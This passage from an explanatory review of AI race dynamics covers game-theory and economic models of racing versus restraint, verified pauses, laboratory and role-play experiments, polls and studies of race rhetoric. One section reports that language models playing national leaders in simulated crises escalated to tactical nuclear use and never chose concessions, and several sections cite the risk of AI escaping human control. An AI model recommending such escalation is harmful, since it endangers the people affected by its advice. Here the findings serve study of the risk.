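| After also doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs in the top row form a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a state gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

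The first change lowers the payoff when both states race, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make several catastrophes more likely. An AI might escape human control, the winner might misuse its AI, or a losing state might start a war to stop its rival. But the result is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. Convincing both governments that a race is dangerous therefore doesn't, by itself, give either a reason to stop.

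The second change lowers the payoff for racing alone, because a lead might not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state may need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, who could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before then. An intelligence explosion could produce a lead that large, but they argue that it would also make the leader's own AI harder to control.

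With the payoffs in the bottom row, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because neither state gains by racing alone. The equilibrium is fragile, because a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains 1 by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. Restraint is robust only if racing alone is worse for a state than mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) take roughly this view in *The Manhattan Trap*, calling the situation a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, but argue that a race would then raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy, so states should prefer to cooperate.

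Suppose, for example, that racing alone is worth 2 and the other payoffs in the bottom row stay the same. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is above one half. Inspections and reassurance can therefore change the decision by raising p. In a prisoner's dilemma they must also change the payoffs, because even a state that trusts its rival completely does better by racing.

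Which table applies depends on what a government believes about three things:

- **The danger of racing alone.** If one project could lose control of its AI even without a competitor, racing alone is worth less, and a prisoner's dilemma can become a trust dilemma.
- **The size of the prize.** If rivals would soon catch up, winning is worth less and losing is less terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for winning but leave the loser's at 0. If the loser's payoff were above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that was racing.
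- **How defeat compares with catastrophe.** A government that thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction will accept large risks to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

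### Does greater danger stop the race?

In formal models of a race, players do not necessarily slow down as the shared danger grows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rational players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes the region larger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed, and once there are enough companies, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also affect companies that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one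 that wins". But if one company credibly committed to caution, its rivals would slow down too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, so slowing down has a cost.

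Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed. If the risk rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is not an equilibrium, and they can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

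With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to stop the race.

The models differ in their assumptions about what one player's restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down. If a rival would build the dangerous system anyway, restraint barely changes the danger, and a player has little reason to consider slowing down. The United States and China are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case because there are only two main rivals, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries. But the leading country could reduce the danger by slowing down only if it could slow all of its own companies.

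Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In a version of the model where companies can hide their newest systems for a while, a very high risk still sustains restraint, however long the systems stay hidden. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can survive only if they stay hidden briefly, because a longer delay lets a company build too large a lead before its rival notices.

### The White House Accord and a race between companies

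On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

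Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a model of three competing companies to estimate what such an accord could achieve. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

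| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, a common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three companies together. To see why racing companies go so much faster, Gan added up the risk of catastrophe month by month. Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month's delay if it cut that total by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing company would need a cut of 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 reflect ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

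The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which change is made first in the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If Gan first made the companies count all the danger they create and then removed the contest, the contest's share would be 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

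Gan's model takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe as judgements in a worked example. Gan built both into the model, then set the reward for arriving early so that the companies would choose the 18-month pace. The 69 months depends on those inputs and on other assumptions, such as compute that doubles every six months and a prize worth half of the industry's final value.

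If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average share of the extra risk that comes from the contest falls to 44%. So the model can't show that competition explains today's pace. It shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for companies to race that fast despite that danger.

The accord doesn't slow the race in the model because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk. If they raised the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%. The companies would undo part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

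One company's promise to slow down would also achieve little. If it cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

Gan's model is about companies, and only some of it applies to states. A state, like a company, may count only its own share of a danger that threatens everyone and may gain from arriving first. But no authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, as a government can on its companies. The prize also differs, since customers can switch to a later product but a state may not recover from military defeat.

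Another of the model's results is that companies slow down if they all publish their discoveries immediately, because none can get ahead. Gan points out that publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, so this result may even reverse when they are included.

### Verified restraint between two countries

With no authority above them to enforce an agreement, states will keep it only while it is in their interest. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) showed that rivals can sometimes avoid a dangerous race, without outside enforcement, if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

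Another possibility is a pause in frontier AI development verified by inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last between two countries. In the model, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and that help fades as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing first place.

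In the model, a 12-month pause by the leading country would lower the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries would lower it to 27%. A joint pause could also last longer, and at 24 months it would lower the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country also completed its takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would be 79%.

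A longer pause will hold only if countries resist the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the rival restarts development and the cheater gets only 1.0. When the chance of being caught is q, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, which is less than the 2.5 from pausing if q is above about 32%.

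Inspections would have to catch cheating quickly, however, because compute keeps growing during the pause and a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, until they cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

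If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

These dates are only illustrations, since Gan says no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. The temptation to cheat may also be stronger or weaker than in the example. Gan assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If a country could gain a decisive advantage only by completing its takeoff first, a follower that cheated would still lose in this example, because the leader would restart and overtake it.

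The comparison between countries may be more informative than the dates. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.9 months the agreement requires, so under Gan's other assumptions a pause would be hardest to sustain between the most evenly matched rivals.

Even a 32% chance of detection might be too low for a cautious government, since more than two-thirds of attempts to cheat would go undetected. The model also includes only the resources that inspections use, not the security risks they create. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a state's weaknesses to its rival.

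## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

Formal models show what rivals would do if they calculated correctly and cared only about the payoffs in the model. Experiments and games show what people do in a similar position, although the players are rarely officials. Surveys show what people want their government to do, which may differ from what it does.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split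 the prize.

Players also earned more points in every round by playing unsafe. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

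Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But a player who was always safe against an always unsafe opponent could expect only 5.4, so even at 90% that player could expect more points by being unsafe too.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups were unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

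The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 players was that players tended to copy each other. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is much weaker. The finding applies to players who were behind after a round in which both had played safely, and is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead taking more risks.

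Both findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their registered predictions had failed. Searching data for enough patterns will turn up some by chance, so exploratory results are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment. The copying effect is probably too strong to be pure chance, but it may not be causal, since some pairs may have been riskier than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it resembles the reaction term in Richardson's equations.

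The experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a rival. A setback also harmed only the winner, so a player who stayed half a step behind was safe. The experiment therefore can't help settle whether a danger to everyone would slow a race, a question on which the formal models' results conflict.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. The players included students as well as staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or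 governance or were training to do so. Of the games held in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a recruitment drive, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep these choices secret. All the teams' choices take effect at once, and the facilitator works out the results, often by rolling dice. If a team builds the most advanced AI, another roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

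Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count, but refer to "the few games" in which this happened. After such an agreement, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed for safety reasons, although facilitators offered that option in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

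These results depend heavily on the game's design. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they set the game up so that companies would get ahead of regulators unless governments acted early. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Facilitators decide whether a treaty can be verified or a company nationalised. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They relied partly on memory, because they had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

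A game also has a last turn, after which nobody can retaliate, so cheating near the end is less risky than it would be between real states. The facilitators report that the Chinese team was usually the more consistent about safety, but this mostly shows how American and European players imagine China. The games are useful for finding possibilities that planners might overlook, such as an attack by the state that is behind, but they can't show how likely they are.

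### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

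| | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how often the models chose all-out war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, although the two sets of games also had different scenarios.

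Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI found much lower rates in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and a strike in less than 2%.

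The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with a 15% chance of making a nuclear threat each turn would make at least one in about 93% of 16-turn games.

Jensen and colleagues also asked models about arms control, which is closer to whether rivals can agree to hold back. Two models refused to cooperate in about 70% of their answers, while two others cooperated in more than half. When the researchers allowed models to reject the options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions. A forced choice between cooperating and refusing may therefore make models look more hostile to agreements than they would be in practice.

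The answers are also unstable. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese instead of English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models running eight imaginary countries all escalated, with no predictable pattern.

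These simulations are weak evidence about human leaders. A model has no family, career or country to lose, and its choices probably depend a lot on how strategists and novelists have written about nuclear war. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The simulations are better evidence about the advice officials might get if they consulted such models in a crisis.

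### What the public wants

Most Americans think it matters that their country leads in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The two surveys' scales differ too much to tell whether support has fallen.

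Pew also asked which country was more advanced, and 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Women were more likely than men to say that China was ahead (41% to 31%) but less likely to call US leadership extremely or very important (36% to 50%), and Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. These are only group averages, but they don't suggest that Americans want to lead because they fear falling behind.

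Other pollsters have asked people to choose between speed and caution: Gallup (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), Fox News (Balara, 2025), Change Research (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*) and Politico (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

| Poll | Choice, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
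| Gallup, US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, registered voters, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Change Research, 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules even if the lead in AI may pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
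| Politico, Americans, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

Most respondents in the Fox News and Change Research polls still favored caution when the question mentioned China. The Politico poll is the exception, even though it named the worst possible danger and 63% of respondents considered that danger a real possibility. One explanation is that people like rules more than slowing down, since rules sound as if they might not require giving anything up.

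The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* fits this explanation. In June 2026 the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

Voters can also want things that conflict. Swartz reports that in March 2025 most voters favoured stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

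Public opinion does not reliably predict policy either. In a poll reported in October (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump has nevertheless opposed slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

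There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, surveyed students at elite Chinese universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. These students may influence policy one day, but they do not represent the country, and their optimism about AI does not mean they want China to beat the United States.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. International rules were therefore least popular in the two countries whose participation in an agreement between rivals matters most, although people who prefer national rules could still accept a treaty.

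EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* cites a petition in which more than 1,100 workers from nearly a dozen AI companies urged the United States to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the signatures don't show what share of AI workers or experts hold that view.

### Does talk of a race change opinions?

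In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 19% of Americans at first preferred policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible. After a prompt about the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did. This suggests that framing AI as a race increases support for faster development, but the prompt was one-sided and the same people answered both times, so some may have changed their answer because they sensed what the pollster wanted.

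The same poll found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In a trust dilemma, that much doubt would make racing look like the better choice.

A stronger test gives different messages to randomly chosen groups and compares their answers. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by the research centre GovAI, describes such an experiment with messages about a US–China arms race. GovAI concluded that communicating the dangers of a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. But the experiment took place before the US chip controls and before most people had used a chatbot, so the same messages might have different effects now.

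The more recent polls can't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, because they also differ in wording, sample and date. A pollster could measure this by asking half of a sample Gallup's question and the other half the same question with a warning about China added.

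## Studies of how governments and the public talk about the race

Text studies analyse what people have already written or said for their own purposes, rather than their answers to a pollster's questions. A researcher first chooses a corpus, the body of text to study, such as every article about AI in three publications. The researcher can then apply a coding scheme, a set of rules for deciding which passages count as race talk, or have a computer calculate a statistic, such as how often two words appear close together.

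Either method can show who calls AI a race and how often, but not whether they believe it, since a general may use the word because he wants a bigger budget. The results also depend on what researchers count as a metaphor. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that researchers define political metaphors inconsistently, and proposes a standard scheme for those used in debates about AI policy.

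### Counting the race frame

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) carried out two early counts. For the first, it searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It looked for a "competition" frame, which included arms races but also Cold War comparisons, battles for talent and rivalry between companies.

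The number of articles that framed AI as a race grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 and then fell as coverage became more varied. China published its national AI plan in 2017, so the plan can't have started this framing, although some of the early articles were probably about companies.

CSET also recorded why each writer or speaker used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, and fewer to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. In the United States, those who used it to call for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. China's absence from that list means little, because the articles were all in English and two of the three publications were American.

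CSET's *Contending Frames* searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. The comparison covers only these four frames, so it doesn't show that most articles about AI described a race. The counts end before ChatGPT's release and the American chip controls.

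Stone's organisation, Diffusion, has since analysed 300,000 words for its *International AI Narratives Research* to see who uses which metaphor. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey that was also a race, while campaigners and academics switched between many metaphors. Public servants described a journey but not a race. Diffusion argues that legislators think officials and companies are making the same point, although only the companies have defined the goal. The companies' consistency could come from coordinated lobbying or from a shared belief.

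### DeepSeek R1 and four readings of a chip

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones but needed a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its rivals used. Within days, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a "wake-up call", and Australia's government considered it a threat to national security, as Brown recounts in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*.

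China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. The editors of the Chinese journal *Beijing Cultural Review* contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with America's runaway tech capital, in a commentary translated for ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* Such praise can be as self-interested as American alarm. UCHRI's *The Fiction of "Socialist AI"* describes how Chinese companies use talk of a distinct socialist path to justify expanding for profit, and how the state uses it to strengthen its control.

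Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared four sets of texts from the months after DeepSeek released R1: official texts from the US government and Xinhua's website, and public posts on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. All four discussed the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek had used to train R1. Nvidia had made these chips less powerful so that it could sell them in China under American export controls.

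| Body of text | Main reading of the chip |
|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks. A House committee accused Nvidia of "skirting" the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. |
| Xinhua's website | A blockade that failed. American sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. |
| Reddit | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. |
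| Zhihu | A sign that China still depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. |

Liu and Widder conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is not simply a fact. These readings don't establish that, because an investor who worries about Nvidia's shares may also believe that China and the United States are racing. Reddit and Zhihu users also don't represent their countries.

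But the two Chinese readings show that state media are a poor guide to what Chinese users think. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) found a similar gap in 20,037 posts about the ethics of AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with regulations, while ordinary users expressed eight emotions, often through satire. Even these posts may understate disagreement, since Chinese platforms remove some criticism.

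Liu and Widder argue more broadly that race talk helps produce its own evidence. Officials use it to justify spending and restrictions, which people later cite as proof of a race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make the H800 chip, DeepSeek trained a good model on it, and American officials cited DeepSeek's success as a reason for more controls. Similarly, the belief that better AI always needs more compute leads to spending on data centres, which then seem to confirm the belief. R1 might have weakened that belief, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build.

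This account helps explain why events seldom change officials' minds. If DeepSeek had failed, they could have credited the controls and kept them. But the account doesn't show that the officials were wrong. Restricted chips may have leaked to China, and efficient methods may make each additional chip more valuable. The cycle can also break, since the Trump administration later loosened chip controls while still talking about a race.

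### What "safety" means in policy texts

Official texts from different countries can use the same words with different meanings. For *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) collected laws, executive orders and strategies that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. Their program moved a 15-term window through each text and recorded which terms appeared together within the window.

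Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) to measure how closely two terms were linked. NPMI compares how often the terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance. It is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the terms only ever appear together. The table shows the term most closely linked to "safety" in each set of texts. The last column is derived from the counts they published.

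| | Closest term | NPMI | Windows with that term | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 | About 213 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 | About 2 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 | 128 | About 50 |

Guo and Zhang infer that European officials treat AI as a product that might injure people, American officials treat it as a system that should work reliably, and Chinese officials treat it as something that could disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If they are right, American and Chinese negotiators could agree to promote "AI safety" and then adopt quite different policies.

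The European result is well supported, but the American one has very little evidence behind it. The window moves forward one term at a time, so a word that appears only once falls inside 15 successive windows. "Robustness" therefore probably appears just once in the American texts. Those texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has revoked.

Guo and Zhang argue that, because the three governments regulate different things, they should not be seen as competing over a single asset. That doesn't follow, because two countries can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still compete for the same chips, engineers and customers. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe what a government says it will do, which may differ from what its officials enforce.

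### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence, and he thinks the story that China is racing comes mainly from American actors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as writing that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the competitors in the race to AGI are mostly American companies.

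Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government was instead promoting the use of AI across the economy, partly to move away from growth based on cheap exports.

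Later documents mostly fit this picture. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It has also made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. The absence of such a move is better evidence than the wording of plans, because a state could pursue superintelligence without mentioning it in public documents but would still need compute to build it.

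Ó hÉigeartaigh also points out that many people who promote the race story gain from it. Transformer's article, which draws on research he co-wrote, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it attracts government patronage.

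However, the funding doesn't all go to one side of the debate. Transformer names CSET and the research organisation RAND among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's efforts to slow China's AI development. Both received money from Transformer's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

There is also evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and his co-authors report this evidence even though they want to prevent a race. They add that China has announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and they cite reports that the authorities warned Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for secrets. President Xi Jinping also has a direct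 role in technology policy. He and other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, drafted a 2024 resolution whose aims include ending China's dependence on foreign core technologies.

These facts show that China's leaders consider AI strategically important and want to control its key technologies. But a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories would also invest in robots, make its own chips and guard its engineers, so the facts don't establish that the leaders want superintelligence. The companies' aims are harder to dismiss, because if American companies can race without a government programme, Chinese companies can too.

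Chinese AI companies still spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this may reflect what Chinese companies can afford rather than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that because Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scaling up compute. That could change if they had more chips.

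China's government policy could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes it as shifting between control and growth, depending on how China's leaders see the country's technological and economic position. China's restraint in 2025 is therefore only a rough guide to what it would do if it caught up or fell far behind.

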